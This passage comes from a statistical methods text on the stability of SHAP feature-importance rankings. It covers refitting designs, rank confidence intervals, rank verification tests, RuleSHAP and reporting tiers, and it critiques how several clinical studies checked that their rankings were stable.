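Balfaqih and Arief also averaged each model's importance values over the seeds and compared the resulting rankings between models. The models agreed mainly on which predictors hardly mattered. Correlations between the full rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, but the top-5 overlap averaged only 0.44 and ranged from 0.11 to 1 across pairs of models.

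Logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks relied heavily on destination columns such as Nigeria and Zambia, while the tree ensembles and the largest network relied more on quantity, unit price, weight and value. A logistics team would therefore focus on routes or cargo depending on which model it trusted.

Poor explanations are unlikely to be why the rankings changed, because each ranking matched the behavior of its own model. Replacing a model's top five predictors with their average values changed the predicted probability by an average of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for five randomly chosen predictors.

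The models may not have been equally good. Mean accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%, and the random forest beat every linear and neural model by more than chance could explain. The models may therefore disagree partly because the weaker ones missed patterns that the trees found. Balfaqih and Arief advise acting on predictors that lead in every candidate model and treating a predictor that leads in only one as a hypothesis.

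### Glucose forecasts over time

When the rows have a time order, you can refit the model to test whether the ranking holds from one period to the next. Xie and Tummala (2025), in *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics*, did this with models that used 113 predictors from sensor data on six people with type 1 diabetes to predict blood glucose 30 minutes ahead. They used five forward-chaining folds, in which each model trains on earlier data and is tested on later data. They ranked the predictors by mean absolute SHAP value in each fold and correlated the rankings.

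The average Spearman correlation was 0.488 for XGBoost, 0.579 for LightGBM and 0.679 for CatBoost. If the two sets of ranks are related roughly as correlated normal variables are, about a third of all pairs of predictors change order between two folds for XGBoost and about a quarter for CatBoost. If the rankings were unrelated, half of the pairs would change order. Xie and Tummala call these correlations reasonable stability and interpret them as about half of the relative rankings staying consistent, but a correlation of 0.5 does not mean that.

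That is a poor result for anyone who reads the list in order. The top of the list could still be stable, as it was in the freight data. Xie and Tummala report that recent glucose readings, active insulin, time of day and recent carbohydrates were consistently near the top, and that neighbouring readings swapped places because they were highly correlated. They judged this by inspecting the lists, however, and a top-5 overlap would have been better evidence. Their advice to report groups such as "recent glucose trends" instead of exact ranks is sound and fits the low correlations better than the word "reasonable" does.

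Xie and Tummala ran the same analysis on the electricity use of ten buildings and on fine-particle pollution at 12 stations in Beijing. The column for $R^2$, the share of variance explained, gives the range over six tree-based models on later data:

| Forecast | $R^2$ on later data | Rank correlation, XGBoost | Rank correlation, CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, 30 minutes ahead | 0.68 to 0.74 | 0.488 | 0.679 |
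| Building electricity, 1 hour ahead | 0.24 to 0.34 | 0.775 | 0.812 |
| Air pollution, 24 hours ahead | −0.35 to −0.09 | 0.767 | 0.746 |

The pollution models predicted later data worse than a constant would have, yet their rankings were more stable than those of the glucose models. In a separate test on the final part of the pollution data, every model's $R^2$ was positive but below 0.10. Xie and Tummala suggest that the models repeatedly detected the same weak but real drivers, such as wind speed and temperature. Alternatively, the bias towards predictors with many distinct values may have produced the same ranking in every fold. In either case, the stability of a ranking is not evidence that the model is accurate.

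### RoSHAP

Some researchers build stability into the importance score itself. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, refit the model on many bootstrap samples, each drawn from the original rows with replacement. In each refit they compute SHAP values for the rows that the sample left out, and add up the absolute values for each predictor. The score of predictor $j$ is

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

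where $P_{0j}$ is the share of refits in which the predictor's total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of its nonzero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of its totals.

An example using gene data from 72 leukaemia patients shows why one fit is not enough. Models trained on three different splits of the data all classified their test patients perfectly, but their top three genes differed substantially. Held-out accuracy could not have helped anyone choose between the three lists.

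In a simulation with 600 rows and 1,000 predictors, only ten predictors were related to the outcome. A single XGBoost model ranked four of them in its top ten and assigned no importance to the strongest one. RoSHAP ranked seven in the top ten with 1,000 refits and eight with ten refits. The 1,000 refits helped more with weak predictors, placing the lowest-ranked of the ten 85th instead of 317th.

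The simulation did not compare the formula with a plain average of SHAP values over the same refits, so much of the gain may come from refitting rather than from the formula. The formula also changes what the ranking means. A predictor with a median of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36, and so ranks above one with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, which scores 20. Predictors that are near-copies of each other are at a particular disadvantage, because credit shifts between them from refit to refit, which lowers each one's median and increases its spread.

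Xiang and colleagues argue that ten refits can be enough because a predictor's total approximately follows a normal distribution, which a mean and standard deviation fully describe. Their proof assumes that the SHAP values of different rows vary independently between refits. This is doubtful for trees, because if one refit uses perimeter instead of area, the SHAP values of perimeter grow for most patients at once. The method also covers only the sampling of rows, and they leave randomness in the model for future work.

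### Several explanations of one prediction

The ranking of predictors for a single prediction can change even when the model does not. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) call the existence of several valid but substantially different explanations of one case "explanation multiplicity". To find the source of the differences, they used one random seed to train the model and another to choose the 100 background rows for the SHAP estimate. They varied one seed at a time over five runs and compared all ten pairs of runs.

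On two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did. On two datasets with about 45,000 rows, rerunning the explainer changed them more. When the explainer was rerun on the same transformer, trained on the larger of two credit datasets, the top predictor differed in 42.9% of comparisons. Using 1,600 background rows instead of 100 reduced the share of comparisons with a different top three from 49% to 19%.

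Here too, the conclusion depended on the measure. The numerical distance between two sets of SHAP values almost never exceeded the level that Hwang and colleagues took from a random model of importance, even where the top three predictors often changed. When several SHAP values are nearly equal, a tiny shift can reorder them.

They also found that explanations can agree from run to run and still depend heavily on how the background data were prepared. Condensing the background data into 100 cluster centres made the runs agree closely. But for a decision tree on the same credit data, the top three predictors differed from those based on the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% when the background was 100 random rows. The SHAP values differ because a condensed background defines a different comparison, not because of an error in the calculation.

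Hwang and colleagues used sampling methods that work with any model, so their figures for the explainer do not apply to TreeSHAP. Retraining can still change the explanation of a single prediction from boosted trees. Caraker and colleagues trained 25 XGBoost models in a simulated lending system with correlated income predictors and found that 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants would get a different main reason for rejection depending on the model.

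### Bootstrap, subsampling and cross-validation

Researchers usually vary the rows in one of three ways. The bootstrap draws as many rows as the dataset has, with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. Subsampling draws fewer rows, without replacement. Repeated cross-validation divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on each combination of four, and then repeats this with a new division.

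They differ in how much variation they produce. For a simple average, refits on a share $f$ of the rows, drawn without replacement, have a variance of

$$\frac{1-f}{f}$$

times the variance between entirely new samples of the full size. At one half, the two are equal. At 80%, the ratio is a quarter, so the standard deviation is half of what it should be. SHAP importance is more complicated than an average, but the direction should be similar, because refits that share most of their rows tend to agree.

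| Design | Different rows per refit | Duplicates | Standard deviation of an average, relative to new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | about 63% | yes | 1 |
| Subsampling, half the rows | 50% | no | 1 |
| Subsampling, 80% of the rows | 80% | no | 0.5 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 80% | no | 0.5 |

Caraker and colleagues found 45 unstable pairs using 80% subsets, but recruiting new patients would probably produce more, because these subsets vary too little. Repeated cross-validation has the same weakness, however many repeats are run, but it gives every patient held-out SHAP values in each repeat. Half-samples vary enough, but each model learns from half the data, so weak predictors may rank lower than they would in the full study.

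A bootstrap sample contains duplicate rows, so if the researcher splits it again for early stopping or tuning, copies of the same row can land in both parts. With 80% of the sample used for training and 20% for validation, about 55% of the validation rows also have a copy in the training part. This makes the validation error misleadingly low, so early stopping comes too late and the extra trees fit noise. The rankings may then look unstable mainly because every refit was overfitted.

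To avoid this, the researcher can set the validation rows aside first and bootstrap only the rest, or validate on the 37% of rows that the sample left out. Those left-out rows cannot then also serve as an untouched test set. Subsampling creates no duplicate rows, but when patients have several visits each, any design can leak in the same way unless the researcher samples and splits the data by patient.

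None of these designs separates the effect of the rows from the effect of the seed unless the researcher plans for it. Changing both in every refit measures their combined effect, which is what another team would face. Fitting models with several seeds to each sample of rows separates the two effects. Averaging over more models will help if the ranking changes mostly between seeds, but only more patients will help if it changes mostly between samples.

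## Testing whether one predictor outranks another

A statistical test can show whether one predictor's lead over another is larger than chance variation would produce, but only for the kinds of variation that its standard error includes. Three kinds matter for a SHAP ranking:

| Uncertainty | What differs on repetition | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error in the SHAP values | the coalitions or background rows that the program samples | more samples (path-dependent TreeSHAP has no such error) |
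| Variation between refits on the same data | the seed, and with it the trees | averaging more refits |
| Variation between samples from the population | the patients | more patients |

New patients can change a ranking in two ways. They can change the model if they are in the rows used to train it, and they can change the average if they are in the rows used to average SHAP values, which may be different rows. Several published tests account only for the second effect. Interval-valued SHAP measures how far a few hypothetical patients could move a SHAP value, and doesn't estimate either effect.

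### Confidence intervals for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, keep the trained model fixed and ask how its ranking would change if the SHAP values came from other rows. A predictor's true rank is the one it would have with infinitely many rows. The method gives every predictor a range of possible ranks:

1. For each pair of predictors, subtract one absolute SHAP value from the other in every row.
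2. Run a paired t-test on these differences in each direction.
3. Adjust the p-values with Holm's method. It multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it.
4. Set a predictor's best possible rank to one plus the number of predictors significantly above it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of predictors minus the number significantly below it.

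A range can miss the true rank only if a significant comparison is wrong. Holm's method limits the chance of any such error to the chosen level, say 10%, so every range contains its predictor's true rank with at least 90% confidence overall.

Neuhof and Benjamini applied this to an XGBoost model of bicycle rentals, using 50 test rows. With rank 1 as the most important, the results were:

| Predictor | Mean absolute SHAP value | Observed rank | 90% interval |
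|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 4 | 3–5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 5 | 4–5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 | 7 |

The candidates for the top three are all the predictors whose intervals reach third place or better. Here they are hour, year, temperature and working day. The researcher can be at least 90% confident that these four include the true top three.

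The intervals are usually wider than they need to be. In most of Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, they covered all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, although the target was 90%. The exception was a simulation in which a few rows had extremely large SHAP values. With Holm's method and 100 rows, the intervals covered all the true ranks in only 8% of repetitions, and adding rows did not help. A bootstrap-based adjustment raised coverage to 63%, but it fell to 14% with 3,000 rows. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend replacing the t-test with a robust test in such cases. Clinical data can also produce long tails, as the mortality model's SHAP values showed for patients with extreme measurements.

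Predictors that the model never uses make the correction stricter without adding information. In a dataset with 118 predictors, 31 had an importance of zero, so each one's rank interval covered all the last 31 places. Comparing all 118 with one another takes 13,806 one-sided tests, but removing the unused ones first would leave 7,482.

### Verifying the top of the list

Many readers care only about the first few places, and a test limited to those can be more powerful than a test of the full ranking. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) test the null hypothesis that the predictor with the highest observed score does not have the highest true score. They reject it only if that predictor scores significantly higher than each of the others at level $\alpha$.

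Let $x_1$ be the leader's score, $x_j$ another predictor's score, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_j$ their standard errors. With $\Phi$ for the normal distribution function, the p-value for this pair is

$$p_{1j}=\frac{1-\Phi\bigl((x_1-m)/s\bigr)}{1-\Phi\bigl((c-m)/s\bigr)},\qquad m=\frac{\sigma_j^2x_1+\sigma_1^2x_j}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2},\qquad s=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2}},$$

where $c$ is the larger of $m$ and the highest score among the remaining predictors. The denominator corrects for choosing the leader after seeing the scores. If no third score exceeds $m$, the denominator is ½ and the p-value is that of an ordinary two-sided Z-test. A third score above $m$ makes the p-value larger.

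Suppose age scores 0.50 and creatinine 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.03. A rare mutation scores 0.35, with a standard error of 0.12 because few patients have it. The p-value is 0.018 for age against creatinine but 0.23 for age against the mutation. The test uses the largest p-value, so it does not confirm that age ranks first.

Comparing the leader only with the runner-up would have missed this. That shortcut is valid when all the scores have the same variance, but it can fail badly when they don't. Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025), who developed the test for unequal variances in *Gaussian Rank Verification*, give an example in which the leader beats the runner-up with a p-value of $2\times10^{-9}$, while the p-value against a third, much noisier score is 0.42.

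The test needs no correction for the number of predictors. If the leader is not really first, some other predictor has an equal or higher true score, and a false claim requires a significant win over that predictor too. Goldwasser and Hooker use the test in two procedures:

- **Order.** Test first place against all lower places, then second place against all places below it, and stop at the first failure. If the procedure confirms $K$ places, the probability that those places are all correct is at least $1-\alpha$.
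- **Set.** Choose $K$ in advance and test each of the top $K$ predictors against every predictor outside the top $K$. If all the tests succeed, the top $K$ are the right ones with the same confidence, in whatever order.

When the tests compare one patient's SHAP values, estimated by sampling, they account for approximation error. When they compare mean absolute SHAP values, they account for the choice of rows in the average. Both kinds of test treat the model as fixed, so they don't measure how the scores would vary if the model were refitted or trained on a new sample.

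Goldwasser and Hooker checked the error rates on neural networks for five datasets. They explained 30 rows from each dataset 50 times with two sampling methods. The highest error rate for any row was 4% at $\alpha=0.05$ and 12% at $\alpha=0.2$. On a German credit dataset, their procedure tended to confirm more places than Neuhof and Benjamini's method with Holm's correction, but the median number confirmed was still one at $\alpha=0.05$ and two at $\alpha=0.2$. At $\alpha=0.05$, the procedure failed to confirm even first place for more than a quarter of the rows.

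The tests assume independent scores, but predictors' mean absolute SHAP values are correlated when they are computed from the same patients. The error rates stayed below $\alpha$ with KernelSHAP, whose scores can be mildly correlated, but nobody has shown that they do with TreeSHAP averages. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (2025) fits this use better because it extends rank verification to correlated scores.

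### A Z-test over refits

To cover variation between refits, the researcher has to refit the model. Caraker and colleagues train $M$ models with different seeds and calculate the difference in importance between two predictors in each. If the differences have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the test statistic is

$$Z=\frac{|\bar d|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}}.$$

They treat a pair as unstable if $Z$ is below 1.96. With only five refits, a t-test would require 2.78 instead, because five values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. A dataset with 30 predictors has 435 pairs, so about 22 would pass a 5% test by chance if all the true gaps were zero. Holm's method can correct for these multiple comparisons.

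The rule for averaging over refits, $M=2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, follows from the same formula. The average of $M$ refits puts the pair in the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$, which is 5% when $\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma=1.645$, and 1.645² is 2.71. For a gap of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.25, $M$ is 2.71 × 6.25 = 16.9, or 17 refits. With 17 refits, the averaged order would be correct about 95% of the time, but the difference would be significant ($Z>1.96$) only a little more than a third of the time. Raising the chance of a significant result to 80% would take about 50 refits.

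Single refits can still disagree often when $Z$ is significant. With a gap of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the normal formula $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$ gives a flip rate of 34%, however many models the researcher trains. Caraker and colleagues interpret a $Z$ of at least 1.96 as a flip rate of roughly 2.5% or less, but by their own formula, a $Z$ of 1.96 with 25 refits corresponds to a flip rate of about 35%.

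In a comparison with 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, the formula was accurate when the gap was at least half the standard deviation. For smaller gaps, it predicted an average flip rate of 40%, but the observed average was 18%. The real flip rate for the pair in the example may therefore be lower than 34%, but it would still be far above 2.5%.

Caraker and colleagues also tried to identify unstable pairs from how often a single model's trees split on each predictor. In the breast cancer data, 94% of the pairs this method flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of all unstable pairs. Refitting is therefore still needed to check the pairs it doesn't flag.

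Researchers should fix the number of refits in advance, because adding refits until $Z$ passes 1.96 makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker solved the same problem for their sampling algorithms. One algorithm uses a sequential test that stays valid no matter how often the results are checked. The other discards the earlier samples for an undecided pair and draws new ones.

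### Why more refits cannot replace more patients

With enough refits, any nonzero gap becomes significant. If the standard deviation between refits is 0.25, a gap of 0.02 gives a $Z$ of 2.5 with 1,000 refits. The result shows that training the model repeatedly on these patients gives one predictor a slightly higher average importance. A different sample of patients could still reverse the order.

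Suppose the average gap itself varies between samples of patients with a standard deviation of 0.15. For an observed gap of 0.10, the two kinds of test then give:

| Refits | Z, counting refits only | Z, counting refits and new patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 17 | 1.65 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 2.83 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 12.65 | 0.67 |

The second $Z$ can never exceed 0.10/0.15 = 0.67, because refitting the same rows doesn't reduce the variation between samples of patients.

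To cover that variation, the researcher has to resample the rows as well, for example with a bootstrap, and average the gap over several seeds within each sample. The standard deviation of the gap across bootstrap samples is then its standard error. Dividing it by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples would again make the standard error too small, because drawing more bootstrap samples doesn't add patients.

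Neuhof and Benjamini also applied their rank intervals to refitted models, and those intervals have this limitation. They trained 10 and then 40 random forests on resampled criminal-justice records and treated each model as one observation. These intervals describe the average ranking over many forests trained on the same records. They would shrink towards single ranks as the number of forests grew, even if the number of defendants stayed the same.

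Two recent papers set out to estimate importance in the population. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) derives approximately normal estimates of the mean absolute SHAP value, treating the SHAP values themselves as estimates from data. The absolute value has a kink at zero, which complicates the mathematics, so the method uses a smoothed version and controls how closely it approaches the original. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) takes a similar approach to conditional Shapley values. It estimates the expected predictions on one part of the data and evaluates importance on another, then rotates the parts.

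Both methods account for variation between samples from the population, provided the estimated functions become accurate quickly enough as the sample grows. Neither provides a ready-made test of ranks, but the estimates in the second paper are jointly normal, so a researcher could use them to test the difference between two predictors.

### RuleSHAP

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) notes that tests based on the SHAP values of test patients are conditional on the trained model, and that including the model's uncertainty is harder and depends on the type of model. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025) solve this in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* with RuleSHAP, which uses a model designed to produce uncertainty estimates. They developed it for researchers who want to discover and test nonlinear effects and interactions in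 the same analysis.

The model is a linear regression with extra yes-or-no terms called rules, such as "over 52 and female":

$$F(x)=a_0+\sum_k a_k\,r_k(x)+\sum_j b_j\,x_j,$$

where $r_k(x)$ is 1 if a patient satisfies rule $k$ and 0 otherwise. RuleSHAP builds and uses the model as follows:

1. Fit a Bayesian linear regression and keep the residuals, so that the rules describe only what straight lines miss.
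2. Fit a random forest to the residuals and use its out-of-bag predictions to estimate a distribution of plausible outcomes for each patient.
3. Grow a second forest in which each tree learns from newly drawn outcomes, and turn its branches into rules.
4. Fit a Bayesian regression to all the rules and linear terms. Its prior, called a horseshoe, shrinks weak terms strongly towards zero and leaves strong ones mostly alone.
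5. Draw many sets of coefficients from the result and compute each patient's marginal SHAP values for every set. The middle 95% of the values form a credible interval.

Earlier rule-based models used the same outcomes to produce the rules and to test them, so the rules fit well by construction and the intervals came out too narrow. The drawn outcomes in step 3 address this problem. RuleSHAP's intervals cover the uncertainty about the coefficients that comes from a limited sample of patients. They account for uncertainty about the choice of rules only indirectly, through the noise in step 3.

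Spadaccini and colleagues fitted RuleSHAP to data from 10,000 participants in HELIUS, a health study of ethnic groups in the Netherlands, after adding four columns of pure noise. None of the noise columns had a significant SHAP value for blood pressure or cholesterol. In the model, age also affected cholesterol differently in men and women. The difference was largest above age 52, which is consistent with a rise in women's cholesterol after menopause.

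In simulations with 500 to 3,000 rows, RuleSHAP separated real from irrelevant predictors better than two other Bayesian tree-based methods. But it needed larger datasets to detect a U-shaped effect, because a straight line cannot describe one and small datasets gave too little evidence for the rules. The method is also slow to run. On a computing cluster, one model took about 40 minutes for 300 rows, six hours for 1,000 and almost five days for 5,000, though the team drew more posterior samples than most analyses would need.

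The intervals are for individual patients' SHAP values, not for ranks. A researcher could calculate each predictor's mean absolute SHAP value for every set of coefficients and count how often one predictor ranks above another, but Spadaccini and colleagues did not test this. Taking absolute values within each set would also count uncertainty as importance, as it does with refits.

### Reporting tiers

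When the data are not enough to determine the order of some predictors, the researcher can report tiers instead of a full ranking. In the invented example below, the standard errors come from bootstrap samples of patients, with results averaged over several random seeds in each sample. The researcher tested all ten pairs of predictors, and eight differences were still significant after Holm's correction.

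| Tier | Predictor | Mean absolute SHAP value (log-odds) | Lead over the next predictor | Standard error of the lead | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | Creatinine | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 2–3 |
| 2 | Urea | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 2–3 |
| 3 | Blood pressure | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 4–5 |
| 3 | BMI | 0.18 | – | – | 4–5 |

The paper's text could then report that age ranked first, creatinine and urea shared second and third place, and blood pressure and BMI shared the last two places.

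Some rankings can't be divided cleanly into tiers. In the bicycle data, temperature ranked significantly above month, but the test could not separate working day from either. Putting all three in one tier would hide the difference between temperature and month, and any split would separate working day from a predictor it might tie with. Rank intervals are the better choice in such cases.

Predictors with an unstable order are not necessarily interchangeable, although Caraker and colleagues suggest describing them that way. A nonsignificant difference may only mean that the study was small, and two equally important predictors can carry different information. Blood pressure and BMI share a tier in the example, but dropping one could still make the predictions worse.

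Reporting ties leaves the ranking incomplete. Five predictors have 120 possible orders, and the tiers in the example are consistent with four of them. Caraker and colleagues argue that the missing information is what would change with the next refit. This is true if the tied predictors are equally important in the population. But if blood pressure matters slightly more than BMI, the tie hides a small difference that a larger study could detect.

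In their simulations with predictors correlated at 0.5, single models ordered pairs within a correlated group inconsistently 16% of the time. Refusing to order pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped cut this to 0.2%, but left about 18 of the 40 pairs unordered. Averaging 25 models gave an order for all 40 pairs, and did so inconsistently 3.8% of the time.

A clinic that can afford only one of the two blood tests also can't use a tie to choose between them. It could choose the cheaper test, or refit the model once without creatinine and once without urea and compare the errors on held-out patients.

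## Checking a ranking in clinical and social data

A standard error from resampled patients is correct only if the patients are independent of one another. Interpreting a bar in the chart by its label also requires that the column measure what the label suggests. Hospital records and social surveys often violate both conditions.

### What these data add to the problem

When a model predicts a risk, the size of the rarer outcome group limits what it can learn. Researchers divide the number of cases in that group by the number of candidate predictors to get the events per predictor. A common rule for logistic regression is at least 10 to 15. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, expected XGBoost to need at least 200. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from synthetic data with 20,000 rows and six relevant columns. With 100 events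 per predictor, the six columns with the highest mean absolute SHAP values almost never matched the six relevant ones. With 200 they still rarely did, although SAGE found the right six most of the time. The held-out AUC was 1.0 with either method, so it could not reveal a wrong selection. The XGBoost results come from one artificial design, so 200 is not a threshold for real studies, but many clinical studies have fewer than 20 events per predictor.

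Patients in one hospital share doctors, laboratory equipment and coding habits, and pupils in one school share teachers. Such clusters make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If each cluster has $m$ members and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of a simple average grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho .$$

With 20 schools of 100 pupils and a within-school correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so 2,000 pupils provide about as much information as 336 independent ones. Clusters also undermine random splits. If one hospital treats sicker patients and uses its own laboratory method, a model can use the laboratory value to identify the hospital. The resulting pattern will hold in held-out patients from the same hospital but may not hold in patients from other hospitals.

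Large surveys often oversample some groups and give each respondent a weight to correct for this. Suppose a survey interviews equal numbers of older and younger adults, though only 20% of the population is older. Loneliness has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.50 among older adults and 0.10 among younger ones, while income has 0.25 in both groups. Without weights, loneliness averages 0.30 and ranks first. Applying the weights lowers it to 0.18, which puts it below income.

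Weights can also change the model. Kim, Rogers and Wang (2026), in *Machine learning models for chronic disease risks using complex survey data*, trained models of hypertension and diabetes on 6,024 adults from three waves of the United States survey NHANES and tested them on 1,926 adults from the next wave. For hypertension, adding the weights left the random forest's top six predictors largely the same, but only a few of XGBoost's top predictors kept their ranks. Kim and colleagues chose XGBoost's settings by a random search each time and compared single fits, so ordinary variation between refits may explain part of the change. Their cross-validation is worth copying because it keeps each geographic sampling cluster whole and leaves at least one cluster from every stratum in the training data. Many published models omit weights, which MacNell, Feinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing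 machine learning methods with complex survey data*, attribute to a lack of suitable software.

Researchers often fill in missing values from the other columns (imputation), which makes the columns more alike and treats a guess as a measurement. If they use all the rows to do this, information passes from test patients to training patients. They should therefore repeat the imputation in every refit, using only the training rows.

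The second problem is that doctors decide what to measure, so whether a result exists is itself informative. Salim and Ibrahim (2026), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, kept HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, although 83% of hospital stays had no result, and coded missing results as "Unknown". Their model can therefore use the doctor's decision to order the test as well as the result. Surveys can have a similar problem. In the NHANES study, one candidate predictor of diabetes was whether anyone had told the respondent that they were at risk of it.

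Columns can also overlap without a correlation check detecting it. *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions* (Kang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used eight predictors, including three ratios of blood-cell counts: neutrophils to lymphocytes, platelets to lymphocytes, and neutrophils to platelets. The third is the first divided by the second, so it adds no information. The team had removed predictors with high correlations or high variance inflation factors, but both measures detect only linear relationships.

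### Four published checks

All four of the following studies report that their SHAP rankings were stable. Kang and colleagues predicted lasting nerve pain after shingles, and Salim and Ibrahim predicted readmission among patients with diabetes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, studied patients after hip-fracture surgery. Coppola, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, predicted which children would need oxygen. The checks behind the word "stable" differ a good deal:

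| Study | Data | What the researchers repeated | New model each time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, fractures | 88 patients, 23 to 42 in the rarer group | 50 cross-validation splits | yes | haemoglobin and age in the top five for daily activities in at least 86% |
| Salim and Ibrahim, diabetes | 101,766 hospital stays, 11,357 readmissions | 100 bootstrap samples | yes | several predictors in the top ten every time |
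| Kang and colleagues, nerve pain | 480 patients, 112 with lasting pain | 100 random splits | unclear | importance varied by less than 5% |
| Coppola and colleagues, pneumonia | 206 children, 42 given oxygen | 100 bootstrap samples of 165 children | not stated | the same predictors in the top five in 98% to 100% |

The fracture study has the most careful design. In each split, Chen and colleagues trained a new random forest and XGBoost model, imputed missing values from the training patients only, and computed SHAP values only for held-out patients. But each training set drew about 70 patients from the same 88, so the results understate how much the ranking would change with new patients. The check did show that the models disagreed about platelet count when predicting recovery of daily activities. It was in XGBoost's top five in 90% of splits but in the random forest's in only 32%. With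 21 predictors, a random order would put it in the top five 24% of the time.

Salim and Ibrahim also retrained their model, but they recorded only which predictors were in the top ten, so the first and tenth predictors could have changed places in every refit without affecting the result. They resampled hospital stays, not patients or hospitals. They acknowledge that stays by one patient could fall into both the training and the test folds of their cross-validation.

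The accuracy figures are another reason for caution. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.664 and logistic regression 0.657, although only XGBoost was tuned. In a separate comparison, coding ten-year age bands by their midpoints gave an AUC of 0.664, and coding them from 0 to 9 gave 0.652. Both codings put patients in the same order, so trees can make the same splits with either. Something else in the procedure must have produced the 0.012 difference, which is larger than XGBoost's 0.007 lead over logistic regression.

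In the nerve-pain study, the methods section describes retraining the model in each fold of a cross-validation, but the results describe recalculating SHAP importance over 100 random splits. The reported variation is small enough to suggest that the same model was used for every split. If a fixed model's SHAP values are normally distributed around zero, averaging their absolute values over a random 70% of the 480 patients gives a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 2.3%, close to the reported median of 2.6%.

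The check also took the eight predictors as given. In a separate analysis, Kang and colleagues repeated the selection of predictors and found that the neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio, which ranked second by SHAP value, had only moderate to low stability. The 100 splits alone do not show that another sample might have excluded it from the model.

Coppola and colleagues computed SHAP values for each bootstrap sample but do not say whether they retrained the model. The coefficients of variation, 12% to 18%, are larger than the roughly 6% that the same calculation gives for a fixed model and 165 children. Retraining could explain the difference, but so could a few children with extreme values or sampling error in KernelSHAP. The model was a support vector machine, which classifies patients by a boundary between the groups, so even retraining it on every bootstrap sample would provide little evidence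 about boosted trees.

### How a stable ranking can be wrong

Refitting repeats any error present throughout the data. In the fracture study, cardiovascular disease was among the most stable predictors of better hip function, and having it raised the predicted chance of improvement. Ten of the 16 patients with cardiovascular disease improved, compared with 13 of the other 72. Every training set includes most of those 16 patients, so the pattern recurs whether or not it exists in other patients. Chen and colleagues suggest closer monitoring or heart medication as possible reasons, but say they cannot rule out chance.

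As in the air-pollution forecasts, a ranking can recur even when the model barely predicts the outcome. For pain relief, the AUC was 0.566 for the random forest and 0.530 for XGBoost, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper still describes bone density, platelet count, sodium and age as robust correlates of pain relief, although bone density, which ranked first in the random forest, was not in XGBoost's top five.

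The nerve-pain study shows that how missing data are handled can change both accuracy and ranking. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.919 on all 480 patients after imputation, but only 0.657 on the 415 patients with complete data. The neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio fell from second to fourth in the ranking. Kang and colleagues conclude that leaving out patients with missing data biases the model and that imputation was necessary.

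Simple arithmetic makes that explanation doubtful. The AUC counts correctly ordered pairs, and the 105 patients with lasting pain and 310 without in the complete data form 79% of the pairs in the full sample. Even if the model ordered every remaining pair correctly, the overall AUC would be only

$$0.79\times0.657+0.21\times1=0.73 .$$

To reach 0.919, the model must also have become much better at predicting the patients whose data were complete. Adding 16% more patients is unlikely to have caused that much improvement. Information leaking from test rows into training could have caused it, but the paper contains too little detail to identify a leak. The team also chose the eight predictors using 70% of the patients, then tested the model on all patients, including that 70%. Recomputing SHAP values over more splits would not reveal a leak or this overlap.

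Sometimes a predictor ranks high because it is part of the outcome's definition. Coppola and colleagues defined their outcome as oxygen given for low blood oxygen or respiratory distress, and respiratory distress at admission was one of their top five predictors. About 20% of the children already had low blood oxygen at admission, and 20.4% received oxygen. For many of them, the decision to give oxygen may have been obvious before the model made any prediction.

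The readmission data have a related flaw. Salim and Ibrahim kept a discharge category for patients who died in hospital, even though those patients cannot be readmitted. Their top predictor, the number of earlier hospital encounters, is useful for forecasting, but they describe it as a proxy for causes of readmission that the records don't include.

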